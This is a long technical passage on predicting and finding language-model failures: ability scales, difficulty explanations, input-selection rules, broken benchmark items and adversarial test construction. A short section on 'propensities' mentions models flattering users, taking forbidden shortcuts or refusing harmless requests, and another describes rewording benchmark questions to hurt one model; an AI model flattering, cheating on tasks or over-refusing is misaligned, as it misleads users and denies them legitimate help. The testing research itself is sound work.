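The researchers trained three failure predictors for each language model. Two were random forests, one given the 19 numbers for each question and the other given the average of the question's word vectors. The third was a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B that received the question's text. The table gives the results from the preprint of *General Scales*, which match the rounded figures in *Nature*. They are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

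| | Ratings | Word vectors | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| AUROC, new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Calibration error, familiar tasks | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Calibration error, new tasks | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| Training time per model under test | 4 seconds | 160 seconds | 300 hours |

On familiar tasks, the ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned model did, but their probabilities were much closer to the observed success rates. On new tasks, the ratings ranked questions better. When the team held out whole benchmarks, the AUROC for the ratings fell further, to 0.75, but the AUROCs for the other two predictors fell much more. Similarly, in Ge and colleagues' results on coding tasks, ratings predicted success on unseen benchmarks better without an embedding than with one.

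As with other pooled scores, these are probably high in large part because the benchmarks differ so much. GPT-4o got 27% of the chemistry questions right and 99% of the date arithmetic. The AUROC within one benchmark could be considerably lower. The team also removed questions that looked ambiguous or had doubtful answer keys. It then removed about 12% of the remainder because two grading models didn't clearly agree on GPT-4o's answer, although ordinary requests include many cases like the ones removed.

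Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. That figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean the predictor is right about 88% of questions.

### Comparing demands with abilities

The ratings also allow a prediction without training a classifier. For each scale, the team plotted the model's success rate against the level, using only questions on which no other rating was higher. They defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences.

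This helps explain why one model can do well on one maths benchmark and badly on another. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical school maths problem in GSM8K demands level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, and the model answers 90.5% of the GSM8K questions correctly. The olympiad problems in the hard half of OlymMATH demand about level 4 and sometimes 5, and the model's accuracy on them is 13.3%.

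To turn these comparisons into one prediction, the team gave each scale $i$ a chance of success $p_i=\sigma(a_i-d_i)$, where $a_i$ is the ability, $d_i$ the demand and $\sigma$ the logistic function from item response theory. An ability of 4.5 gives a 92% chance at level 2 and 38% at level 5. The chance of guessing correctly supplies a nineteenth value, and a generalised mean combines them all:

$$S=\left(\frac{1}{19}\sum_{i=1}^{19}p_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}.$$

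With $r=1$ this is the ordinary average, and smaller values of $r$ give more weight to demands the model can't meet. The best of the three settings in the supplement to *General Scales* was $r=0.25$, with an average AUROC of 0.757, compared with about 0.84 for the forest. Its calibration error was 0.106, about ten times the forest's. The formula may do worse partly because one impossible demand barely lowers the mean. If 18 values are 98% and one is 12%, it still predicts a 90% chance of success, although the one unmet demand should make the model fail.

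### How many ratings are needed

The supplement also shows how well a random forest does with fewer ratings or a different rater. The table gives average AUROCs, which differ from the preprint's in the third decimal place.

| Features | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19, rated by GPT-4o | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| All 19, rated by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
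| All 19, rated by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |
| The six most useful | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

The last row comes from a much simpler method, in which GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. (The supplement's captions seem to swap new tasks and new benchmarks for this method, so the table follows the ADeLe scores quoted in those captions.) On familiar tasks, the full set of ratings predicted failures far better than this single rating. On new benchmarks the gap shrank to 0.05, and the single rating had about four-fifths of ADeLe's advantage over guessing. Giving GPT-4o a rubric for overall difficulty made its single ratings slightly worse at predicting failures.

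ADeLe's separate scales add most on tasks like those in the training data, where the random forest can learn which combinations of demands cause a given model to fail. On a new benchmark, the scales help mostly by indicating how hard a question is overall. Unlike a single difficulty score, they can still show why a question is risky, for example because it needs specialist chemistry.

The six most useful features did almost as well as all 19 on new benchmarks. They were unguessability, logical reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, identifying relevant information, and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. The team chose these six by their importance on the same battery, so the result may slightly overstate how well they work. The most important features differed between model families, so the team argues for keeping all 19.

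### The cost of rating

The four-second training time does not include the time spent producing the ratings. GPT-4o could write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each of the 18 scales, a total of up to 18,000 per question, and it also had to read 18 long rubrics. The team limited most of the models under test to 2,000 tokens per answer and the reasoning models to 16,384. The actual outputs were presumably shorter than these limits, but rating a question could easily take more computation than answering it.

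By the definition used for failure predictors, ADeLe's ratings are not cheap features for a tester who wants to run one model once on short questions. They make more sense when many models share the same ratings, as 15 did here, or when a run is expensive. Running an agent that uses 100,000 tokens per task, for example, would cost much more than rating the task. Using an 8-billion-parameter rater or only the six best features would reduce the cost of rating, with the losses shown in the table.

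Human raters are far slower. The researchers took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale. At that rate, a person would need about 11 to 22 minutes to rate one question on all 18 scales.

### Older models and missing hard questions

The 15 models are well behind those in use at the end of 2026, and the results suggest that newer models may be harder to predict. The additional fall in AUROC on new benchmarks came mainly from models that reason at length before answering. For example, with DeepSeek-V3's ratings, AUROC fell from 0.876 on familiar tasks to 0.802 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.844 to 0.673 for o1.

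The ADeLe team give two explanations. The battery has very few questions at level 5 or above, and the best models still answer many of those correctly, so the ratings can't separate what these models can do from what they can't. The 20 benchmarks also cover different parts of the scales, which leaves gaps in the training data. The team propose adding harder levels, which wouldn't change the existing ratings, and choosing training questions that fill the gaps. They expect better coverage to make scores on new tasks and benchmarks as high as those on familiar tasks, but that remains a hypothesis. Harder levels also need raters who understand the questions, since some of the human raters' disagreements arose because a question was beyond their expertise.

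More levels would not help with failures that have little to do with what a question demands. As the team acknowledge, two phrasings of a question usually get the same ratings even if the model answers only one of them correctly. The same would presumably be true of the juggling problems on which gpt-oss-20b failed mainly when the fraction was 2/7. They all require the same arithmetic, so a predictor could not use the ratings to find the cluster of failures. Scales based on human difficulty are also likely to give low levels to questions that are easy for people but hard for models, such as those in *Humanity's First Exam*.

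GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the models under test, and its failures were the easiest to predict. They were also the easiest to predict when DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.1 8B did the rating, which makes it less likely that the result came from GPT-4o rating questions as hard when it couldn't answer them.

### Letting a model propose the reasons

The ADeLe team wrote their scales before looking at any failures. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, had a language model propose reasons for difficulty after comparing hard questions with easy ones. They used three datasets: the GSM8K maths problems, a set of logic puzzles, and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can use common sense to fill a blank in a sentence. Each has between 1,267 and 1,396 questions. The method has four steps:

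1. It estimates one difficulty number per question by item response theory, from the recorded answers of 3,811 to 5,000 language models.
2. It shows Gemini 3.1 Pro some hard and easy questions, with their answers and difficulties, and has it propose reasons for the difference. Gemini compares either five pairs of questions or a group of 20 hard questions with a group of 20 easy ones.
3. After merging reasons that overlap, it has a second model decide whether each reason applies to each question. The result is a list of yes-or-no features.
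4. It selects the reasons that best predict difficulty on questions kept apart for this purpose, and fits a linear formula to them.

The table shows some of the top reasons and their effect sizes on test questions. Cohen's $d$, the effect size used here, is the difference in average difficulty between questions the reason applies to and the rest, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.8 is large.

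| Dataset | Proposed reason for difficulty | Share of questions | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | later steps depend on earlier results | 51% | 0.90 |
| GSM8K | the solver must derive a rate, ratio or percentage | 9% | 1.17 |
| GSM8K | the answer key contains an error | 1% | 2.06 |
| Logic puzzles | the solver must put at least five things in order | 24% | 1.42 |
| Logic puzzles | the answer depends on the complete order | 17% | 1.26 |
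| WinoGrande | the sentence leaves out a step in a causal chain | 26% | 0.56 |
| WinoGrande | a contrast reverses the expected relationship | 14% | 0.07 |

Faulty labels have a larger effect than anything the question demands. A rater needs the answer key to spot them, and testers don't have one for ordinary requests.

On new questions from the same dataset, the reasons explained 37% of the variation in difficulty for GSM8K and 58% for the logic puzzles. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, explained 36% and 65%. The reasons are about as good as a predictor that learns its own features, and they are much easier to understand. They also contain some information that RoBERTa misses, since adding them to RoBERTa raised the share it explained on GSM8K from 36% to 47%. Adding them made almost no difference on the puzzles. This may be because the puzzles come from six subtasks, including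 ordering problems with three, five and seven objects, and RoBERTa can predict much of the difficulty by recognising the subtask.

On WinoGrande, the reasons explained only 9% of the variation in difficulty, and RoBERTa did slightly worse than predicting the average difficulty for every question. Cui and colleagues point out that people also find these questions hard to judge. When human annotators compared two WinoGrande questions, they agreed with the measured difficulty 73.4% of the time. Under the simple statistical model that Cui and colleagues use, this corresponds to explaining about 45% of the variation. They call 45% a ceiling, but a predictor could in principle use clues that people overlook. By the same conversion, explaining 9% of the variation means putting about 60% of pairs in the right order, well below the human rate.

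Each test used questions from the same dataset the reasons came from. This prevents the predictor from scoring well just by telling one benchmark from another, but the tests don't show whether reasons found in school maths would predict failures on anything else.

### Changing the difficulty by editing the question

A property can correlate with difficulty without causing it. To test for causes, Cui and colleagues randomly chose 50 test questions from GSM8K and 50 from the logic puzzles, and had a language model edit them. Each edit was meant to change only the property that one of the reasons describes. One reason is that the solver has to keep track of four or more things. Adding shirts to a problem about the price of shorts, trousers and shoes made it harder, and removing a dog from a problem about four dogs made it easier.

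Cui and colleagues then ran 16 or 17 models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, on the original and edited questions.

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Edits that worked as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, harder | 45.0% | 29.8% | 100 of 141 |
| GSM8K, easier | 25.6% | 57.8% | 47 of 51 |
| Logic puzzles, harder | 60.6% | 36.8% | 52 of 67 |
| Logic puzzles, easier | 36.8% | 65.3% | 47 of 55 |

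The changes in accuracy were large on average and also for some fairly capable models. Yi-1.5-9B-Chat fell from 88.1% to 37.3% on the puzzles that the edits made harder, and Llama 3 8B rose from 43.1% to 94.1% on the maths problems they made easier. Three models became more accurate after edits meant to make questions harder, but all three had scored below 15% on the originals.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the reasons identify real causes of failure, but it is less clear how specific those causes are. Adding shirts to the shopping problem also adds text, numbers and another arithmetic step, any of which could lower accuracy. Cui and colleagues didn't compare their edits with edits guided by rival methods, because each reason applies to different questions and a fair comparison is difficult. About three in ten of the edits meant to make a maths problem harder didn't,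 so a tester still has to run the edited questions to find out which ones work.

### How well people and models forecast failures

The supplement to *General Scales* reviews studies suggesting that people are poor at predicting which questions a model will get wrong, which gives testers more reason to use a trained predictor. In a forecasting test by Carlini, people were only marginally better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance. Vafa and colleagues found that people who had used a model tended to overestimate how well it would do later, particularly with larger models and when the stakes were high. In 2024, a group led by Lexin Zhou, also the lead author of the ADeLe paper, found that people's predictions became less reliable as models became more capable.

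The human judgements of WinoGrande look better, with 73.4% of pairs correct, but people were comparing two questions, so they only had to judge which was harder and didn't need to know how good the model is. Testers who use people to choose inputs should therefore probably have them rank candidates instead of estimating each one's chance of failure.

GPT-4o's overall difficulty ratings are an indirect measure of how well a model can predict its own success. On familiar tasks, they predicted GPT-4o's failures with an AUROC of 0.768 and Llama 3.1 405B's with an AUROC of 0.766, so they showed no sign of capturing weaknesses specific to GPT-4o. However, the prompt mentioned only the question's difficulty, and GPT-4o might have done better if it had estimated its own chance of success. Kadavath and colleagues' models did better on trivia, but only after training on thousands of their own graded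 answers.

Newer models also predicted difficulty for other models unevenly. Cui and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro ten example questions with their difficulties and asked it to estimate the rest. Its estimates explained 35% of the variation on GSM8K, close to the trained predictors, but only 14% on the logic puzzles, and on WinoGrande they were worse than predicting the average every time. Claude Sonnet 5's estimates explained between 4% and 8% on each dataset. This measure penalises estimates that are on the wrong scale as well as those in the wrong order, so both models may rank questions better than these figures suggest.

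### From inability to unwanted tendencies

The failures discussed so far are those where the model couldn't find the right answer. Testers also look for cases where a model does something it shouldn't, such as flattering a user or taking a forbidden shortcut. The ADeLe team call such tendencies propensities and propose adding scales for them, including some related to safety and fairness. In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a member of the team calls this extension particularly exciting and says it could help test whether models are aligned and under control.

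A scale for propensities could work like the scales for abilities. A rater could score how strongly an input encourages the unwanted behaviour, from 0 for a neutral request to 5 for one with an urgent deadline and an obvious way to cheat. The model's propensity would then be the level at which it shows the behaviour half the time, and testers would choose inputs above that level.

Some parts of the method would not carry over directly. The ability scales refer to how many people could answer a question, and temptation has no equally natural reference. For some tendencies, failures could also occur at both low and high levels. For example, a model may refuse harmless requests because it is too cautious, or help with dangerous ones because it isn't cautious enough. A random forest can learn such a pattern, but ADeLe's ability curves can't, because they assume that success only falls as the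 level rises.

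## Choosing test inputs from an existing pool

Many testers already have more inputs, such as logged user requests or old benchmark questions, than they can run. A failure predictor can rank them by risk, but the tester still has to decide which ones to run.

### Three selection rules on one pool

Suppose a company has 12 logged requests to its customer-service model and can run only about four of them as tests. The failures have four causes, one for each subject.

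| Subject | Predicted risk of each request | Requests that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time zones | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | all four |
| Currencies | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | the one rated 0.6 |
| Refund rules | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | one of the two rated 0.1 |
| Addresses | 0.15, 0.05 | the one rated 0.15 |

The simplest rule is to take the top $k$, the requests with the highest scores. With $k=4$, all four tests go to time zones.

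The tester could instead sample in proportion to predicted risk. The 12 scores add up to 5, so testing each request with a probability of 0.8 times its score gives four tests on average. The riskiest request has a 72% chance of being tested and the safest a 4% chance.

The tester can also group similar requests into clusters and run the riskiest from each. With the four subjects as clusters, the tester runs the requests rated 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.15, and all but the one rated 0.2 fail. The tester misses the failing refund request because another refund request, which passes, has a higher score.

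| Rule | Failures found, on average | Different causes found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Top four | 4 | 1 |
| In proportion to risk | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Riskiest in each cluster | 3 | 3 |
| Four at random | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Random testing finds slightly more causes than sampling by risk, because the predictor gave low scores to two of the four causes. This result depends on failures being common in this pool. If one request in 1,000 failed, four random tests would almost never find a failure.

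The top-$k$ and cluster rules can never select the failing refund request. Sampling by risk gives every request a known chance of selection, so the tester can correct the failure count with importance weights.

### One failure many times

The top of a ranking can fill up with inputs that trigger the same failure, as it did in the driving search where most of the failures were copies of logged ones. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model failure that could have the same effect. In one reading question, a model had to say which of two events happened second, and it named the first. The researchers generated more questions of that form, and three models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small) got over 85% of them wrong. If a pool held several hundred such questions, a good predictor would rank them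 all near the top, and a tester with 100 runs might find no other failure.

Clustering by embedding would probably gather these questions, since they share their wording. It is less suited to another failure that Vendrow and colleagues found, in which the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a division that had already come out whole. For example, it answered 738 buses when exactly 737 were enough. It made this mistake on 20% of questions whose answer was a prime number. A cluster of word problems about buses would mix prime answers with others. Even if the tester could separate out the prime ones, they would need 11 tests for a 90% chance of seeing the mistake, so one test per cluster is often too few.

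Slice detection uses the results of tests already run to look for groups of related errors. Cui and colleagues describe one such method, EDISA (Hua and colleagues, 2023). It fits bell-shaped clusters to the examples' embeddings, their correct labels and the sizes of the model's errors, so the examples in a cluster are similar in content and in how badly the model does on them. A tester can run a first batch, find the error-prone groups, then test a few more inputs from each. The method can't find a group if none of its inputs have been tested. When Cui and colleagues adapted EDISA and several other methods to explain item difficulty, these baselines produced only five to ten useful explanations before further ones added mostly noise.

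### Spending some tests on inputs that look safe

A tester who follows the predictor's scores won't find a dangerous input that the predictor scores low. Clotho, the method that ranks inputs by hidden states, therefore fills half of each labelling batch with inputs far from those already chosen. Each pick is the input whose nearest chosen neighbour is farthest away. For example, if the inputs lay on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 10, and 0 had already been chosen, the next picks would be 10 and then 5. Yoon and colleagues took this rule from adaptive random testing, an older software-testing method. They set the default share to one half because they had no prior knowledge of the hidden-state space.

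This rule covers a wide range of inputs with few tests, but it also tends to pick outliers, such as empty messages or pasted gibberish, because they are far from everything else. Random draws from the low-scoring inputs find fewer unusual cases per test, but their results are easier to interpret. By the $3/n$ rule, 100 such draws without a failure give 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of the low-scoring inputs fail. If there are 10,000 of these inputs, up to about 300 could still fail.

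### Why the hardest items are often broken

A question can look hard because its answer key is wrong, its wording is ambiguous, or the grader rejects a correct answer. Any rule that selects likely failures also picks these flawed questions along with the real failures.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 items in a pool have wrong answer keys. A model answers all 100 correctly, so the grader marks it wrong on each one. If the model truly fails on 200 other items, it has 300 apparent failures, and a third of them are false. If an update then cuts its true failures to 20, it has 120 apparent failures, and five in six are false.

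With $b$ broken items and $m$ true failures, the false share is

$$\frac{b}{b+m},$$

which approaches 1 as the model improves. The broken items are still only 1% of the pool. A tester who examines failures of the better model will nevertheless spend most of the time on faulty questions.

A predictor trained on results that include broken items, such as the GSM8K questions with flawed answer keys that Cui and colleagues found, can learn to give high scores to whatever those items have in common.

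Benchmark builders can raise the share of broken items in a pool before a tester selects from it, by keeping only questions that models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, tested every submission on leading models and rejected those that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). This filter removes easy questions with correct answer keys but keeps those with wrong keys, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. If 5% of submissions had wrong keys and the models could solve 80% of the rest, questions with wrong keys would make up 21% of the final set.

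### What audits of benchmarks found

Vendrow and colleagues at MIT cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks that many researchers considered solved. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every one that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. For example, one GSM8K problem contradicts itself by starting with ten cattle stalls and later having twenty.

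| Benchmark | Average errors per model, original | Average errors per model, cleaned | Share of errors due to bad items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic stories) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

On most of the benchmarks, bad questions caused more than half of the apparent errors. Wrong answer keys were a small part of the problem. In their sample of 300 GSM8K questions, Vendrow and colleagues corrected one answer key and removed 26 badly written questions. They would have missed any bad question on which every model matched the answer key, so their counts are minimums.

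After the cleaning, all 24 models tested still got at least one of the 274 remaining GSM8K questions wrong. A developer who dismissed the last few errors on an old benchmark as noise would have missed these real failures.

Later audits found more serious problems in harder benchmarks. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The experts accepted 668 as released, repaired 1,143, and could not settle whether the other 689 were valid. The accuracy of eight models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose text or answer had been wrong.

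In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured what a tester finds when looking only at failures. They took every question from four physics benchmarks for which the grader had marked all of the attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. Physicists then decided what had caused each apparent failure.

| Benchmark | Apparent failures | Faulty question or key | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
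|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The model was at fault in only 12 of the 250 cases, or 5%. Some of the grading errors were trivial. On a question about the tension in a rope, the PHYBench grader gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt6)$ because the key had $\sqrt6P/18$, which is the same quantity. Ansari and colleagues also audited two other benchmarks, where experts reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them. Across all six benchmarks, they attributed 194 of 308 errors to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model.

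On HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. Most of this rise follows from removing questions. The audit cut the set from 202 questions to 116. If the model had never answered any of the 86 removed questions correctly, removing them alone would have raised its score to about 82%. The experts looked for flaws only in questions the model had failed, so flawed questions that it passed stayed in.

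Even careful cleaning leaves many broken items. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82), or 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

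OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken, and engineers in a separate review, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

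Some of the faults worked in the models' favour. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem. Weak tests let incomplete solutions pass, so a tester who examines only failures won't find this fault.

Ge and colleagues predicted task difficulty on benchmarks that included both SWE-bench sets, so some of that difficulty may have come from faulty tests.

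### Tests chosen against one model

A test set selected for one model's failures gives an unfair comparison with other models. Suppose two models each fail on 300 of 10,000 inputs, and 100 of these failures are shared. On a test set made of the first model's 300 failures, the first model fails on all 300 inputs and the second on only 100. The second appears to fail a third as often, although both fail equally often on the full 10,000.

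A developer who tests an update on the old version's failures can make the same mistake. If the second model is the update, it appears to have fixed two-thirds of the failures, but it has also introduced 200 new ones that are not in the test set.

Researchers once used this kind of selection deliberately to make benchmarks harder. The best-known method, AFLite, appeared in 2020 together with WinoGrande, the common-sense benchmark whose difficulty Cui and colleagues found so hard to predict. AFLite works as follows:

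1. A language model, called the adversary, turns each question into an embedding.
2. The program trains many simple classifiers to predict the answers from these embeddings, each on a different random part of the data.
3. It removes questions that a large enough share of the classifiers answer correctly.
4. It repeats the process on the remaining questions until a round removes only a few.

The remaining questions are those whose answers a simple classifier can't predict from the adversary's embeddings. Other benchmark builders asked people to write questions that a particular model would get wrong.

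Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite on four datasets with each of 18 models as the adversary in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45% (guessing gives about 33%).

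The filter most hurt models that came from the same pretrained model as the adversary. Almost all of them fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. The ranking of the other models also changed from one adversary to the next. Stronger adversaries left more questions whose answers human annotators had disagreed about, so this filter too may have collected ambiguous or mislabelled items.

Phang and colleagues also partly defend these test sets. Stronger adversaries made the questions harder for nearly all models, not just for models related to the adversary. Some change in the models' ranking is normal when every model scores close to chance, because a few questions can then change the order. Questions on which human annotators disagree can also be valuable if the scoring allows for more than one reasonable answer. The paper recommends testing a wide range of models and not using the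 adversary to judge how hard a set is.

These findings concern small models from 2021 and earlier, but newer work has found a similar problem. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tried to clean a Ukrainian exam for judges by removing questions that a model could answer from the four options alone. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options in eight random orders, without the question, and dropped items it answered correctly at least five times. This left 8,128 of 11,990 items. With the question hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining items, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

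A score below chance suggests that the selection was fitted to the model. RoBERTa-Large also scored below chance on two rounds of ANLI, a dataset whose writers had tried to fool that model. Most of the other models Ovcharov tested could extract little from the options alone, so filtering with a weaker model failed mainly against the few strongest models.

The imbalance can also be deliberate. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, reworded questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, in ways that hurt one model's performance more than that of others. The changes could alter the models' ranking.

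Cleaning a benchmark can bias it in favor of a model if the cleaners examine only that model's failures. Ansari and colleagues removed broken questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, but not those that only other models had failed. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. It is unclear from the data how much of this increase came from auditing only GPT-5.6-Sol's failures.

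A test set weighted toward inputs that one model is likely to fail on suits a tester who only wants to find that model's failures. The weighting becomes a problem when the tester compares models or treats the score as a measure of reliability in ordinary use.

### Checking a selected test set

The first step is to regrade the failures. Someone who knows the subject should decide whether the question has a clear answer and whether the answer key is right before judging the model's response. Ansari and colleagues used this order, and OpenAI's engineers also formed their own view of each task before using the automatic analysis. The reviewer should also regrade a sample of passes, because regrading failures alone can only raise the model's score.

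If there are too many failures to regrade, the tester needs a way to choose which to examine first. Krsteski and Meyer suggest comparing each task's observed difficulty with its predicted difficulty. A task that is much harder than predicted may be broken, and one that is much easier may have been in the models' training data. In their two examples from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the difference was +1.41 for a task whose description left out a necessary detail and −0.56 for one that a model had memorised. But the predicted difficulty was 0.05 for both tasks, so checking which task agents failed more often would have given the same result.

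Comparing the selected inputs with a random sample from the same pool shows how much difference the selection made. If the model fails no more often on the selected inputs than on the random ones, the predictor isn't helping. If broken items are much more common in the selected set, the tester should regrade it before counting the failures or training on them. Developers can also run each new version of the model on a fresh random sample, which can reveal failures that a list of old ones would miss.

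The tester can run a second model on both the selected set and the random sample. If the two models do about equally well on the random sample but the second does much better on the selected set, the selected set overrepresents inputs that the first model in particular gets wrong.

The second model can also help find wrong reference answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that when a weak model outscores a strong one on a question, the reference answer is often plausible but wrong. The Beam team kept a training question if the strong model's success rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher than the weak model's, or if the weak model never succeeded. The second condition lets some wrong reference answers through, because both models score zero on such a question if they both give the true answer. The team therefore also gave a model each question with its reference answer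 and dropped the question if the model judged the answer invalid.

When two strong models independently give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the tester should check the key first. A person still has to decide which answer is right, because models often share misconceptions.

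## Writing new inputs that are likely to fail

A pool of old questions or logged requests may contain no input that exposes an important weakness, so testers also use a language model, called the generator, to write new inputs. The failure predictor screens out those it predicts the model under test will handle correctly, and testers run that model on the rest. They then retrain the predictor on the results.

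### The loop

1. Train the failure predictor on graded runs of the model under test, or of similar models.
2. Show the generator some known failures and have it write new candidates.
3. Discard candidates that have no single right answer or that nearly repeat an earlier test.
4. Score the others with the predictor. Keep the riskiest, along with a few chosen at random.
5. Run the model under test on these and grade its answers.
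6. Add all the results, including the passes, to the training data. Retrain the predictor and go back to step 2.

Suppose a model has failed on the question "A film starts at 22:50 and lasts 95 minutes. When does it end?" The correct answer is 00:25. The table shows how this question changes over two rounds, with made-up scores.

| Round | New version of the question | Predicted risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
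| 1 | The film starts at 19:10 | 0.1 | dropped without a run |
| 1 | The film starts at 22:50 and has a 20-minute interval | 0.7 | the model fails |
| 1 | The film starts at 19:10 and cost $48,750,000 to make | 0.8 | the model passes |
| 2 | A bus leaves at 23:30, takes 50 minutes and runs 10 minutes late | 0.7 | the model fails |
| 2 | The film starts late in the evening | not scored | discarded, no single right answer |

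The predictor had learned that the model often fails on questions with many digits, so it gave its highest score to the question about the film's budget. The model answered that question correctly, and retraining the predictor on this result corrects the mistake. The predictor now gives less weight to digits and more to times that run past midnight, so the bus question gets a high score in round 2.

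### What guides the search

A failure predictor needs only the input, so the tester can reject a candidate without running the model on it. Training the predictor does require labelled runs, however. If 1 in 20 candidates fails, random testing takes an average of 20 runs to find a failure. If 3 in 10 of the candidates the predictor selects fail, it takes about 3.3. A predictor trained on 1,000 labelled runs therefore saves as many runs as its training used once the tester has found about 60 failures, or sooner if the labels come from earlier tests or other models.

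Testers can also use similarity to known failures to predict new ones, which doesn't require training a predictor. They run the model until it has failed a few times, then use embeddings to find or write inputs close to those failures. They don't have to run the model on the candidates they reject, but the search tends to stay close to the first failures.

Scoring the model's output requires running the model at least once on each candidate input, so the score can't rule out candidates before they are run. But the tester can use a wrong answer, or the reasoning behind it, to decide what to try next.

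Early systems used people or much smaller models. In AdaTest, by Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), a language model suggested tests similar to earlier failures, and a person kept the valid ones as examples for the next suggestions. NaturalAdversaries, by Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022), identified the words that most influenced a classifier and had a language model write natural-sounding text around them. Lee and colleagues (2023) applied Bayesian optimisation to sentence embeddings, fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using its predictions and uncertainty to choose the next input. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProEval* that Lee and colleagues' method relied on penalties for repeated wording to keep the failures varied.

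### Searching Wikipedia for gaps in a model's knowledge

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, search by similarity to known failures. Their method, stochastic error ascent (SEA), looks for facts that a model gets wrong among 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs:

1. SEA draws 40 paragraphs at random from 13 subject categories.
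2. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions per paragraph, some of them rewordings, and the model under test answers them.
3. If the model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, SEA records the paragraph as an error.
4. SEA finds the 50 paragraphs most similar to each error, comparing article abstracts before paragraphs to save time. It draws 40 of the paragraphs it has found for the next round.
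5. It also tracks which errors led to which paragraphs. If the paragraphs reached from an error have an average error rate below one half, it stops searching from there.

Twenty rounds take 20,000 questions. Song and colleagues ran the search on eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, a Llama model trained on R1's outputs, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. For four of the models, they compared the similarity search with choosing paragraphs at random, and found that the error rate rose steeply and then levelled off with the similarity search but barely rose from round to round with random paragraphs.

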